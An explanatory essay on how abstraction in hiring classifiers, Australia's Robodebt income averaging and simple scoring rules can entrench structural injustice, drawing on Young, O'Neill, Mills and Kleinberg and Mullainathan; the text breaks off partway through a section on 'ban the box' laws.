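# Abstraction and injustice: how AI and data systems can entrench unfair outcomes by leaving out the particulars of a case

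## What a classifier keeps of a person and what it leaves out

A classifier is a procedure that sorts people or things into classes using recorded facts about them. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, courts to estimate which defendants will miss a hearing, and employers to narrow down job applications. These classifiers use only a few facts about each person and leave out the rest. Leaving facts out of a description without asserting anything false is called abstraction. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that in an already unjust society, such abstraction can perpetuate injustice even when the classifier is accurate and nobody who built or uses it intends harm.

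Hiring is a good example of the steps. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants.

### One applicant, step by step

Ruth, an invented applicant, handled insurance claims for nine years, then left work for eight months to nurse her father after his stroke. Now she is applying for a claims job at another insurer, which buys its screening software from a vendor.

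Before the software learns anything, somebody has to decide which facts about Ruth it will take as input. These facts, called features, are her years of experience, her highest degree, the number of her skills that match the job advertisement and the longest gap between her jobs. They leave out the reason for the gap and the fact that she spent much of it disputing bills with her father's health insurer. The employer settled some of the features when it wrote the advertisement, and the vendor settled the rest when it designed the form, perhaps without deliberately choosing them. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) remark in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that such choices often happen implicitly, "as accidents of opportunity and access to data".

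Some employers do filter applicants by gaps in employment. For *Hidden Workers* (2021), Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed employers in the United States, Britain and Germany in early 2020. Among those whose software ranked or filtered applicants for middle-skills jobs, 48% filtered on gaps of more than six months. They reasoned that people with recent experience tend to have better skills. But a gap can also result from a difficult pregnancy, a sick relative or a military spouse's new posting, and the filter has no input for the cause. Other vendors use different facts. The company pymetrics, whose records from 2018 to 2022 Bommasani and colleagues obtained, had applicants play 12 or 16 online games and took its features from how they played. Its system would not have recorded Ruth's gap or her nine years of experience.

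The software also needs an outcome to predict, called the label. The insurer wants good claims handlers, but its records don't directly show who is good, so it has to use something they do record. Suppose the managers pick "still employed here after twelve months". That label leaves out how well people did the work and why the leavers left. It also leaves out everyone the firm turned away, since nobody knows how they would have done. At pymetrics, the positive examples were the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role, and the negative examples came from random profiles in the company's database. The client influenced the model mainly by picking those employees. Such a label reflects whether someone plays the games like current employees more than whether they would do the job well. Better labels are often unavailable. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's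 public employment agency, had no data from employers on what happened after shortlisting, so its analysis ended there.

The vendor's engineers then run a learning algorithm over the records of past hires, and out comes a rule that turns any set of features into a score. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes the ideal rule as a kind of lookup table. With X for the features and Y for the label (1 if the person stayed, 0 if not), the score for a combination of features x is

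r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

which is the share of people with that combination who stayed. Say the records hold 40 past hires with Ruth's combination, of whom 18 stayed the year. Her score is 18/40, or 0.45. Everyone else in her cell gets 0.45 too, a cell being a set of people whom the model scores alike because it ignores the differences between them. (A real table would have far too many rows to fill, so learning algorithms approximate these shares.) Nobody decided at this stage to ignore Ruth's father. That happened when somebody chose the features, and no skill in the learning step brings him back.

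A score is not yet a decision. The vendor sets a threshold of 0.5, the same cut-off that pymetrics used in its published results, and Ruth falls below it. The software marks her "do not recommend", and from here on nothing separates her from an applicant who scored 0.05. A threshold of one half is right only on a particular assumption about costs. Write p for the score, a for the cost of recommending someone who would leave, and b for the cost of rejecting someone who would stay. Recommending has an expected cost of (1 − p)a and rejecting an expected cost of pb, so recommending is cheaper whenever

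p > a / (a + b).

If the insurer thought that losing a good claims handler and wasting an interview were equally bad, the threshold would be one half. If it thought that losing the handler was three times as bad, the threshold would be one quarter and Ruth would go through. The calculation includes only the employer's losses unless someone adds what Ruth loses by being rejected.

The last step is the decision, which formally belongs to a recruiter. In the pymetrics data, each position drew 2,404 applications on average, and the software did not recommend 41.8% of all applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat those applications as rejected, since no staff could read so many. Ruth also can't explain herself if the form has no box for explanations. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives an example from a system that decided who qualified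 for a state-provided caregiver. In the field for foot problems, an assessor entered that one person had none, because the person was an amputee.

Newer screening tools may process the whole CV, but their output is no more detailed. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), a model gives each CV a score from 0 to 100 for how well it matches a given job, and a rule then turns the score into "fit" or "not fit".

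### Two kinds of error

Suppose 100 people apply to the insurer and 40 of them would stay the year if hired. That 40% is the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome. The software recommends 42 people: 30 of the 40 who would stay and 12 of the 60 who would not. The 12 are false positives, so the false positive rate is 12 in 60, or 20%. The 10 people it rejected who would have stayed are false negatives, so the false negative rate is 10 in 40, or 25%. The software is right about 78 people in 100, but software that rejected everybody would be right about 60, so accuracy alone is not enough to judge it.

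Who suffers from an error depends on what the system flags. Selbst and colleagues point out that a false negative in résumé screening can end a candidate's application, while a false positive makes a little extra work for the employer. When a court uses a score to decide whom to hold before trial, a false positive can keep someone locked up.

The number of errors also depends heavily on the description. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) simulated the screening of 1,000 pairs of résumés and jobs. Keyword matching passed 45% of the qualified candidates. A "semantic" system, which goes by meaning rather than exact words, passed 92%, and more of the candidates it passed were qualified (89% against 62%). Both methods abstract from the same résumés, so some of the errors come from abstracting badly, and engineers can reduce them. Ruth's case is harder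 because no algorithm working from the same four features could tell her apart from the others in her cell. She may well be one of the 10 false negatives, even if 0.45 is exactly the right figure for that cell.

### Abstraction as computer science teaches it

Selbst and colleagues recall that computer science students learn about abstraction almost on their first day. Students learn to describe a system as a black box, by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. This description leaves out the system's inner workings and where its inputs came from. Such abstraction is a large part of what makes machine learning useful, because an engineer with a good method for two-way classification can use it to predict loan defaults, repeat offences or bad hires without learning much about banks, courts or offices. Selbst and colleagues object that fairness is a property of whole social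 systems rather than of the black box.

How good is a given abstraction? *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) holds that this depends entirely on the questions people put to it. A physicist who models a weight sliding along a frictionless plane throws away the position of every atom in the plane, and for most purposes loses nothing. Ruth's four features may serve the insurer's question, which is who will stay a year. They are useless for finding out whether people who nurse their relatives can get back into work. (A description that is false of her, as opposed to merely thin, would raise the separate problem of idealization.)

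### Structural injustice

Nobody in Ruth's story did anything most people would call wrong. If she suffers an injustice, it is the kind the political philosopher Iris Marion Young called structural. *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) describes Sandy, a single mother whose building has been bought by a developer who plans to turn it into condominiums. Sandy finds almost nothing she can afford near the suburban mall where she works. She spends her savings on a car so she can live further out and finds a flat, but she now faces homelessness because she cannot pay the three months' rent the landlord wants as a deposit.

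Young denies that this is Sandy's own failing, since she works steadily and keeps to the rules. She also denies that it is bad luck, "like being struck by lightning", because anyone could predict that a city with a healthy market economy and little non-profit building will run short of decent cheap housing. No individual is to blame either, since the agent who helped Sandy search went out of his way for her, and landlords commonly ask for such deposits. A landlord who turned her away out of contempt for single mothers would have wronged her personally, but she would face the same rents, bus routes and deposit without him.

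In a later paper, *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) writes that structural injustice exists when institutions together put large categories of people "under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation" of the means to develop and use their capacities, while giving others power over them or an abundance of resources. It can exist without any individual acting wrongly or any state being repressive. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, infer from this that an inspector who checks each part separately may pass every one and miss the injustice. Such structures also sustain themselves. In Young's example, people move to the suburbs because they think them safer and more comfortable. Better schools and shops follow them and the city neighbourhoods lose resources, which makes the belief truer.

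Young moves quickly from "socially caused" to "unjust", and admits that some would contest this step. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, separate the theory's explanation of how a disadvantage comes about, which social science can supply, from the theory of justice that condemns it. A reader could accept the account of how classifiers work, reject the theory of justice, and conclude that there is no injustice for classifiers to entrench.

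### The argument

For those who do accept it, the argument about classifiers has four premises.

1. Classifying people requires dropping facts about them.
2. Institutions' records and aims decide which facts survive.
3. In an unjust society the dropped facts include morally relevant ones.
4. Decisions made without those facts shape later lives and later data.

The conclusion is that abstraction can entrench injustice without error or ill will.

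Any classification of people leaves out facts about them. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026), a critique of the categories that AI systems impose, grants that these systems need compression and that abstraction is not automatically harmful. The trouble starts with the choice of which facts to keep. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025) observes that leaving something out means assuming it is inessential. The people who make that assumption are usually the ones who keep the records. An insurer knows when its staff joined and left because it needs the dates for payroll, but it has no comparable reason to know who was nursing a parent. Sometimes whole groups are missing. The Barcelona audit found that adults over 55 were absent from the agency's hiring pipeline, so its records could hardly show how such applicants fare.

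Tang, London and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, show that even researchers who study fairness tend to discard morally relevant facts. The Adult dataset, a standard test for fairness methods, contains no addresses, and a popular software package for building similar tests from US census data removes them from all but one of its tasks. Yet where people live affects their schools' funding, the air they breathe and their distance from a hospital, and such conditions continue to do harm after prejudice has declined. *Abstracted Away* (2026) describes a blunter omission in a data science course that instructed students to delete anomalous people from a medical dataset as noise. The students writing about it recognised themselves among the anomalies, and they believe that disabled people, queer people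 and ethnic minorities are the most likely to be deleted this way. Their account comes from one classroom and includes no count of who was deleted, but the mechanism is easy to believe.

An omitted fact matters only if knowing it would, or should, have changed the decision, and the argument has to show this in each case. If the insurer had read all about Ruth's father and still rejected her, the fault would lie in its aims, and a fuller record would not have helped her.

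The usual mathematics of classification assumes that a prediction has no effect on the outcome, which *Classification* says is often false. Ruth's rejection lengthens her gap, and the next employer's software uses the longer gap as input. Meanwhile, the insurer never learns whether she would have stayed. Fuller and colleagues found that the long-term unemployed had applied for an average of 44.2 jobs each over five years and received 1.2 offers. A survey like this cannot show how many of those refusals came from filters.

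The pymetrics data come closer to isolating the software's effect. The company stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor result could hurt a person's chances with several employers. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large firms, total rejection was about as common as expected by chance. When Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 of the pymetrics applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52. But under a more realistic pattern of applications, people had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of total rejection below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

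A few real cases are enough to show that abstraction can entrench injustice, though not how often it does. It does not follow that institutions should record everything about a person. No description is complete, and the blindfold on statues of Justice reflects an old hope that judges will be fairer if they cannot see who is on trial. Bureaucracies adopted fixed rules partly for the same reason, to restrain officials who decided by whim or favour. A recruiter who has the discretion to consider what happened with Ruth's father could also hold her accent against her.

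## Abstraction and idealization

In *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (1989) argues that people who object to "abstract" reasoning about justice are usually objecting to reasoning that relies on something false, not to abstraction itself. Her argument may apply to Ruth's rejection, even though everything the insurer's software recorded about her was true. If the rejection was unfair, the reason may be that the decision relied on something false, rather than that the software left facts out.

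### O'Neill's distinction

Abstract reasoning leaves out some facts and does not depend on them. For example, a rule that anyone with a ticket may board the bus works the same way whatever the passengers' sex, wealth or reasons for travelling. Idealized reasoning depends on people having some characteristic, and goes wrong when someone applies it to people who lack it. If a council cuts the bus route because the passengers can always drive, and some of them have no car, it has relied on a false claim about those passengers rather than just left out facts about them.

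O'Neill does not object to abstraction itself. All language abstracts, since even the fullest description leaves something open, and nobody objects to abstraction in mathematics or accounting. Idealization worries her because its false descriptions tend to flatter people, presenting them as better informed, more rational and more independent than anyone is. Some people come closer to that picture than others. A theory built on it appears to cover everyone, but it makes those who fit it badly look defective.

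O'Neill's main example comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents or idea of a good life. So far this is abstraction, because the argument has to work whoever the choosers are. But Rawls also needs them to care about later generations, so he suggests thinking of them as heads or representatives of families. One person can speak for a whole family only if its members' interests coincide or the family is already just. Neither is true of a family in which the husband controls the money, and if he also speaks for his wife, her complaint may never come up. O'Neill accuses Rawls of assuming that families meet these conditions when he should have asked whether they are just, though she does not accuse him of insisting that heads of families be men.

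Her own proposal takes two steps. She starts by looking for principles that many different people could all adopt, without assuming that they are ideally rational or independent of each other. Deception fails this test, because if everyone practised it nobody would trust anyone and there would be no one left to deceive. Coercion fails too, since its victims cannot act on the coercer's principle while they are being coerced. These principles are very abstract, and O'Neill admits that they do not tell anyone what to do in a particular case. (Neither, she adds, do the principles of any local culture.)

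The other step is therefore to judge actual circumstances. She suggests testing whether the people an arrangement constrains could have refused it, or renegotiated the parts that might have been different. If they had no real choice, their agreement does not make the arrangement just. Institutions that deal with vulnerable people have to do more to pass this test, because vulnerable people agree to things so easily. Ruth's application form would do badly, because she has to fill it in to get the job and it has no room for an explanation.

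### The case against abstraction itself

Other critics think O'Neill is too lenient about abstraction. Iris Marion Young had earlier attacked the ideal of impartiality in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). Under that ideal, a good judge sets aside her own position, her feelings and the particulars of the people before her, and reaches the conclusion that any reasonable person would reach. Young replies that nobody can do this. A judge who tries still has a particular point of view, and if she belongs to a privileged group, she is likely to mistake its outlook for a universal one. Young adds that the ideal gives officials an excuse not to listen to the people affected, since a decision-maker who is already impartial has no need to hear from them. She would rather have those people debate the matter together, with special representation for oppressed groups.

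The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and her co-author Cummins (2019) raise a similar suspicion about machine learning in *Algorithmic Injustices*. They complain that learning systems act on "pattern-based abstractions" of who people are and pick up stereotypes instead of causes. People who fit the stereotypes badly, often those at the margins of society, bear the consequences. Birhane and Cummins propose a "relational ethics" that starts with the people a system harms most, rather than with solutions that benefit the majority, and puts understanding ahead of prediction. In their view, researchers should ask why the patterns in a prison's records exist before building a model to predict crimes there, for instance. Designers should also recognise that classifying people helps to create a social order, and expect ideas of fairness to change.

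In her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane contrasts this relational view with rationality, which she calls the dominant orthodoxy. She also distrusts the urge to "fix" bias. As *Five views on the foundations of data science* summarises her argument, the word "fix" suggests there is one correct pattern to find, when even the decision to model the data as they are reflects somebody's values.

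Young's argument seems strongest against the false belief that the judge has no standpoint, and O'Neill could simply call that belief an idealization. Birhane and Cummins grant that technical solutions are necessary, though often superficial, but they do not say what an employer with thousands of applications for a job should do. Every critic of abstraction also uses it. "Those disproportionally impacted" and "single mothers" are both categories, and without such categories Young could not have shown that Sandy's trouble was more than bad luck.

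O'Neill objects to replacing abstract principles with attention to context, because the local context may itself be oppressive. She was responding to the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who held that theories of justice ignore a different moral voice, one of care for particular people, which Gilligan associated with women. Where custom keeps women at home, a judge who respects custom will keep them there too, and praise for women's special gift for caring can support "relegation to the nursery and the kitchen". Even ordinary descriptions of a household can hide a woman's disadvantage. People can excuse her low wage by thinking of her as a wife with a husband to support her, and excuse her dependence on him by thinking of her as a wage-earner. By switching between the two descriptions, they can avoid noticing that she is badly off both as a wife and as a wage-earner.

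The same danger exists in Ruth's case. A recruiter who knew about her father might sympathise. But if he came from a place where everyone expects daughters to do the nursing, he might conclude that she would soon be away from work again. More context helps her only if he also accepts some general principle, such as that employers should not punish people for caring for their relatives. This reply works well against anyone who wants context alone. It works less well against Birhane and Cummins, because their instruction to start with those harmed most is itself a general principle that a local custom could violate. In practice they may be closer to O'Neill's two steps than their language suggests.

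### Mills and the sceptics

The philosopher Charles Mills used O'Neill's distinction to criticize his own profession. In *“Ideal Theory” as Ideology* (2005), he argues that "ideal theory", the kind of political philosophy that describes a perfectly just society, is partly an ideology, a set of ideas that reflects a group's illicit privilege and helps to preserve it. (Others later made the same criticism of research on fair algorithms.) Mills still wants general theory rather than a collection of local stories. He thinks an approach that avoids idealization can apply to everyone and still reflect what oppressed people have experienced. His models are concepts such as patriarchy and white supremacy, which are very general but, he believes, describe something real, so that "while they abstract, they do not idealize" (quoted in seminar notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison).

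Those notes question Mills's account because any society has endless characteristics, and the account doesn't specify which of them a good abstraction must keep. *“Non-Idealizing Abstraction” as Ideology* (Kong, 2017) makes the objection political. It argues that power affects whose experiences people treat as typical, so a general concept like patriarchy may fit the more privileged women best and leave out the rest.

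In *Idealization and Abstraction in Models of Injustice*, Leif Hancox-Li (2017) goes further and denies that the distinction can serve Mills's purpose. Hancox-Li presents a dilemma. If a description counts as an idealization only relative to the modeller's purpose, nobody can condemn it just by inspecting it. If the word instead has a sense that doesn't depend on purpose, every model in political theory contains idealizations, including the ones Mills likes. People can also learn a great deal from false models. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which Hancox-Li cites, households on a board move whenever too few of their neighbours are like them. Real cities and families are more complicated, but the model shows how sharp segregation can arise when nobody wants it, which students of structural injustice need to know. Hancox-Li agrees with Mills that philosophers should pay more attention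 to oppression by race, class and gender, but offers other reasons for doing so.

In *Uncommon Features*, Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò (2022) takes Hancox-Li's side but locates the fault in the conclusions people draw from a model. He points out that claims about the world come from these conclusions and not from the model itself, so critics should examine the conclusions. His example is the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who designed an ideal democracy based on consensus for African societies recovering from colonial rule. Wiredu drew mostly on Ashanti history and ignored many local differences because he wanted a design that people could use across the continent, and it would be odd to call him an accomplice of the powerful for that.

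Favara, in *Abstraction and Idealization*, takes a position in between. She accepts that abstraction and idealization are logically different, and defends this against philosophers who say that leaving a fact out amounts to denying it. Describing human beings as having limited rationality does not deny that they have other properties. But she thinks the distinction gives very little guidance, because there are endless true descriptions of anything and "avoid falsehoods" does not help anyone choose among them. The average height of adults, for example, is a fact but is useless for most questions of justice. She thinks we should ask whether a description suits its purpose. Even a false description may be suitable, at least when the purpose is to understand something rather than to decide what to do. O'Neill could accept much of this, since Favara notes that O'Neill allows idealization in science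 and economics and rules it out only in reasoning about how to act.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what is at stake when a government reasons from an idealized description. It ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare payments that people had supposedly received by under-reporting their wages. It relied on what the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, calls "a simple calculation", and did not use machine learning.

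The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services checked the income that people on benefits had reported. The department took a person's annual wages from the tax office, divided them evenly over the fortnights of the year, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that the report had been right, and billed those who did not.

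Joel is an invented casual worker who serves food at a stadium, and the benefit rates in this example are also invented. He works 13 of the year's 26 fortnights, scattered across the season, and earns $2,000 in each, or $26,000 in all. In the other 13 he has no work and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Claimants can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and they lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. Joel truthfully reports zero earnings for the fortnights he claims, so he receives 13 × $500 = $6,500 and is entitled to all of it.

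Now the department averages his income:

$26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight.

On an income of $1,000, the benefit would fall by

0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450,

which leaves $50. The department concludes that it overpaid Joel by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, and sends him a bill for $5,850. With the 10% penalty that the scheme could add, he owes $6,435. His true debt is zero.

Nina, by contrast, earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hid it from the department while claiming the same 13 payments as Joel. She does owe the $5,850. But because she and Joel have the same annual wages and benefit record, the calculation treats his case as if it were the same as hers.

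According to the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, whose overview appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department often spread the wages over the period of employment the employer had stated, which was not always a full year. If Joel had worked his 13 fortnights in one block and his employer had given the exact dates, he would have had no bill. But employers could give the financial year instead. Deanna Amato, whose test case in 2019 led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then claimed a student benefit. The department averaged her wages over all twelve months.

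Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission and found that hardly any recipients had steady earnings. Among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, as did around 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. More than 80% of the others had periods when their income was over $200 a fortnight above or below their average. Since the 1980s governments had amended the law more than 20 times to encourage claimants to take this sort of part-time and casual work. The data came from the Department of Social Services, so the government could have checked its assumption of steady earnings before it sent any bills.

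Besides steady work, the scheme assumed that recipients would receive and understand its letters, manage an online system and find payslips from as long as five years before. The department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had since closed. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, yet the department averaged the income of the rest and raised debts against them. O'Neill makes much the same complaint about theories of justice, which assume that people have information and abilities they lack and then judge them on that basis.

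Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 suspicious files a year by hand. By the end of 2016, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and had recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them.

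In July 2023, the Royal Commission reported that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a verdict Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that help would come when it was needed. Averaging defeated that aim because it credited people with income in fortnights when they had none. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

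Robodebt is a poor example of injustice without error or ill will. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it by the Royal Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared the other four. One of the two had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully. Many of the staff who ran the scheme may have meant no harm, but it survived in good part because people concealed what they knew.

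The government has since cancelled the debts that rested on averaging and refunded what it had collected. A class action settlement in 2021 added about $112 million. After the Royal Commission uncovered new documents, two members of the class sought to appeal, and on 23 June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. They can choose either a fixed payment, which a general rule sets at $1,000 or $1,750 depending mainly on whether the government had taken money from them, or an individual assessment, which can bring much more but requires evidence. Services Australia, in *New robodebt class action settlement*, expects the fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027 and the individual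 ones to begin in mid-2028.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to have them reviewed, and publish the underlying rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommends that the government consider a body to audit such systems. Publishing the rules seems particularly well suited to exposing idealizations, because anyone who had worked casual shifts could have seen what was wrong with dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income.

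### How far the distinction goes

O'Neill's distinction fits Robodebt closely. An annual total leaves out when Joel worked. This did little harm while officials used such totals to pick files for checking, because that decision did not depend on when the money came in. The department later used the same kind of data to conclude that Joel owed $5,850. Whether he owed that money did depend on when he earned his wages, so the conclusion was sound only if they were steady.

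The case could also support Hancox-Li and Táíwò's view. Joel did earn an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The falsehood appears only when somebody treats that average as his income in a particular fortnight, so one could say that the fault was in the inference rather than the arithmetic. The choice of words makes little difference here, because either way an auditor would check whether the people concerned had steady incomes.

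It matters more for Ruth. Her four features and her score are all accurate, so an auditor who looked only for false assumptions could pass the insurer's software without comment. If he took up Favara's question about purpose, he would at least have to ask whether those four facts are enough to decide who gets an interview. Favara gives no method for answering it, though, and the insurer and Ruth may well disagree about what the purpose is. Ruth's score describes people the insurer hired in the past, so a recruiter who takes it for a finding about Ruth in particular is making a false assumption and has started to idealize.

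## Grouping different people together

A recruiter may understand that Ruth's 0.45 is an average and still reject her because of it. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves that, under certain assumptions, giving everyone in a cell the same score hurts disadvantaged groups in particular and gives decision-makers a reason to discriminate. The harm to these groups isn't obvious, since shared scores might just have been a little less accurate for everyone.

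### The model

Each applicant to a college, say, has a feature vector, which is a list of facts about them. In the basic version every fact is a yes or a no. Each applicant also belongs to an advantaged group, A, or a disadvantaged group, D. A function f gives the applicant's true value, meaning whatever the college really wants. Two applicants with the same features x have the same value whichever group they come from:

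f(x, A) = f(x, D).

D's disadvantage is that fewer of its members get the chance to acquire good features. Write μ(x, A) for the share of all applicants who belong to A and have features x. The disadvantage condition is that whenever f(x) > f(x′),

μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D).

In other words, the ratio of A's to D's rises steadily with the value of the features.

The college may not want to use f, perhaps because it would need too many facts or nobody could understand the result. So it sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average value. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call such a scoring simple if every cell fixes some features and leaves the others open, and at least one cell mixes applicants whose true values differ. A college gets a simple scoring when it drops a feature or sorts people with a short series of yes-or-no questions. It admits people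 from the highest-scoring cell downwards until it runs out of places. Efficiency is the average true value of the people it admits, and equity is the share of them who come from D.

The theorems, which also assume that different sets of applicants do not have equal averages by coincidence, are these:

1. For every simple scoring there is another scoring that does at least as well on both efficiency and equity however many places there are, and strictly better on both for some number of places.
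2. Take any scoring that mixes people of different value and makes no use of group membership. Splitting its cells by group never lowers efficiency and never raises equity, and for some numbers of places it makes efficiency strictly higher and equity strictly lower.

### A college that stops reading essays

Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with a college that drops the admissions essay. Suppose groups A and D have 100 applicants each, and 60 of A's and 30 of D's wrote strong essays. An applicant with a strong essay has a value of 10, and one with a weak essay has a value of 5. The college has 90 places.

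| How the college fills its 90 places | Average value | Share from D |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores essays and draws lots | 7.25 | 50% |
| Admits D's strong essayists, then draws lots | 7.8 | 61% |
| Ignores essays and ranks by group | 8 | 0% |
| Ranks by true value | 10 | 33% |
| Takes the best 45 from each group | 9.2 | 50% |

If the college ignores essays, all 200 applicants share one cell, with an average value of (90 × 10 + 110 × 5)/200 = 7.25. It can do better by admitting D's 30 strong essayists first and drawing lots among the remaining 170 for the other 60 places. Those 170 average about 6.8, so the whole intake averages 7.8. About 25 of the 60 will come from D, so D gets 55 of the 90 places. The intake's average value and D's share of places both rise, as the first theorem guarantees.

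Now suppose the college still doesn't read essays but knows which group each applicant comes from. The average value is 8 for group A and 6.5 for group D, so a college that cared only about value would fill every place from A. The college created this incentive to discriminate when it stopped reading essays, because before then a strong essay was worth 10 whoever wrote it.

The incentive can even be strong enough to make group membership more useful than a real qualification. Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine that a good applicant has at least two of three skills. Suppose that nine in ten members of A and one in ten members of D have each skill, and that the groups are equally large. If an employer can check only one skill and hires everyone who has it, 91% of those hired will be good. If he checks no skills and hires everyone in A, 97% will be good. Group membership is the best single clue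 to all three skills here, even though it has no effect on anyone's ability.

### How the first proof works

The proof works on one cell at a time, each mixing people of different value and containing both groups. Because a simple cell either fixes the group or leaves it open, such a cell must contain A's and D's with exactly the same range of features, so some of the best people in it are D's. Moving a few of these D's into a new cell raises their score to their true value, which is above the old cell's average, so they move up the queue. The old cell's average falls slightly, but if few enough people leave, the cell keeps its position in the queue. The college now reaches good applicants from D sooner, and it does no worse on either measure, however many places it has.

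The harder case is a scoring whose mixed cells each contain only one group, because promoting a good D might only move her past other D's. To get around this, Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that, under the disadvantage condition, A's with some combination of features must get a strictly higher score than D's with the same combination. If the combination's true value is at least as high as the A's score, they promote a few of the D's who have it. If it is no higher than the D's score, they demote a few of the A's who have it. If it falls between the two scores, they move a few from each group into a new cell in the middle.

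Some of these repairs move only some of the people who have the same features and belong to the same group, so the college would need something like a lottery to choose whom to move. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that at least one scoring can be improved only by a repair of this kind.

### What the theorems leave open

Collecting more detail may not be enough to improve a college's admissions. The first theorem shows only that some more complicated scoring is better, and the most obvious kind, ranking applicants by true value, may not be. That ranking fills all 90 places with strong essayists, which raises the average to 10 but cuts D's share from 50% to 33%. An official who cares mainly about D's share could reasonably prefer the lottery.

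But the essays give the college better options. If it reads them and takes the best 45 applicants from each group, it keeps D's share at 50% and gets an average of 9.2. Both this rule and the improved lottery require the college to know who belongs to D and to prefer some of them to equally good applicants from A. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that admissions offices often consider some kinds of disadvantage, such as where an applicant grew up. If the group is a race and the decision is about a job, the law may forbid this preference.

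The assumptions about f are also demanding. Nobody has a table of its true values, so an employer has to estimate them from records, and the smaller the cells, the more the estimates depend on luck. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that this is one reason learning algorithms favour simple models, which often predict new cases better. Their revised scoring is an improvement when the averages are the true ones, but it could easily be worse when they are estimated from a few hundred records. The value f might also be the wrong thing to aim for, for example if essay marks mostly reflect coaching.

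The model also assumes that group makes no difference once the features are known. Suppose customers are ruder to claims handlers from D, who therefore leave sooner than equally qualified handlers from A. An insurer would then have a reason to prefer applicants from A, however much it knew about each applicant. The assumption can also fail in D's favour, since someone who wrote a strong essay at a bad school may have more talent than someone who wrote an equally strong one at a good school. Both seem likely in a society with structural injustice, so the model probably describes only part of the problem.

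The theorems also require more than D being worse off on average. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, A's average value is 0.182 and D's is 0.174, but D has more of the very best applicants. If a college sorts applicants by one of the two features and ignores the other, D's average is higher than A's both among those who have the feature (0.825 against 0.72) and among those who lack it (0.05 against 0.047). This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison between two groups reverses once each group is divided up. Using group membership would then help D. It is debatable whether such a group is disadvantaged in the ordinary sense, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan do not know how far they could weaken their condition. They also leave open whether the results extend to weighted sums of features, a kind of score that is also in use.

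People also think in categories. If stereotyping means treating distinguishable people as though they were the same, the theorems apply to the recruiter's judgment as much as to his software.

### Ban the box

Many American job applications used to have a box for applicants with a criminal conviction to tick. "Ban the box" laws make employers remove it and wait until later in the hiring process to ask about convictions. *Criminal Justice and Employment Discrimination* (Granik and Kulow, 2026) counts 37 states and over 150 cities and counties that have adopted such a law or a stricter version. The laws use abstraction to protect applicants, since the employer is supposed to meet them before learning about their records. Supporters also hoped the laws would help Black men, who are more likely to have a record.

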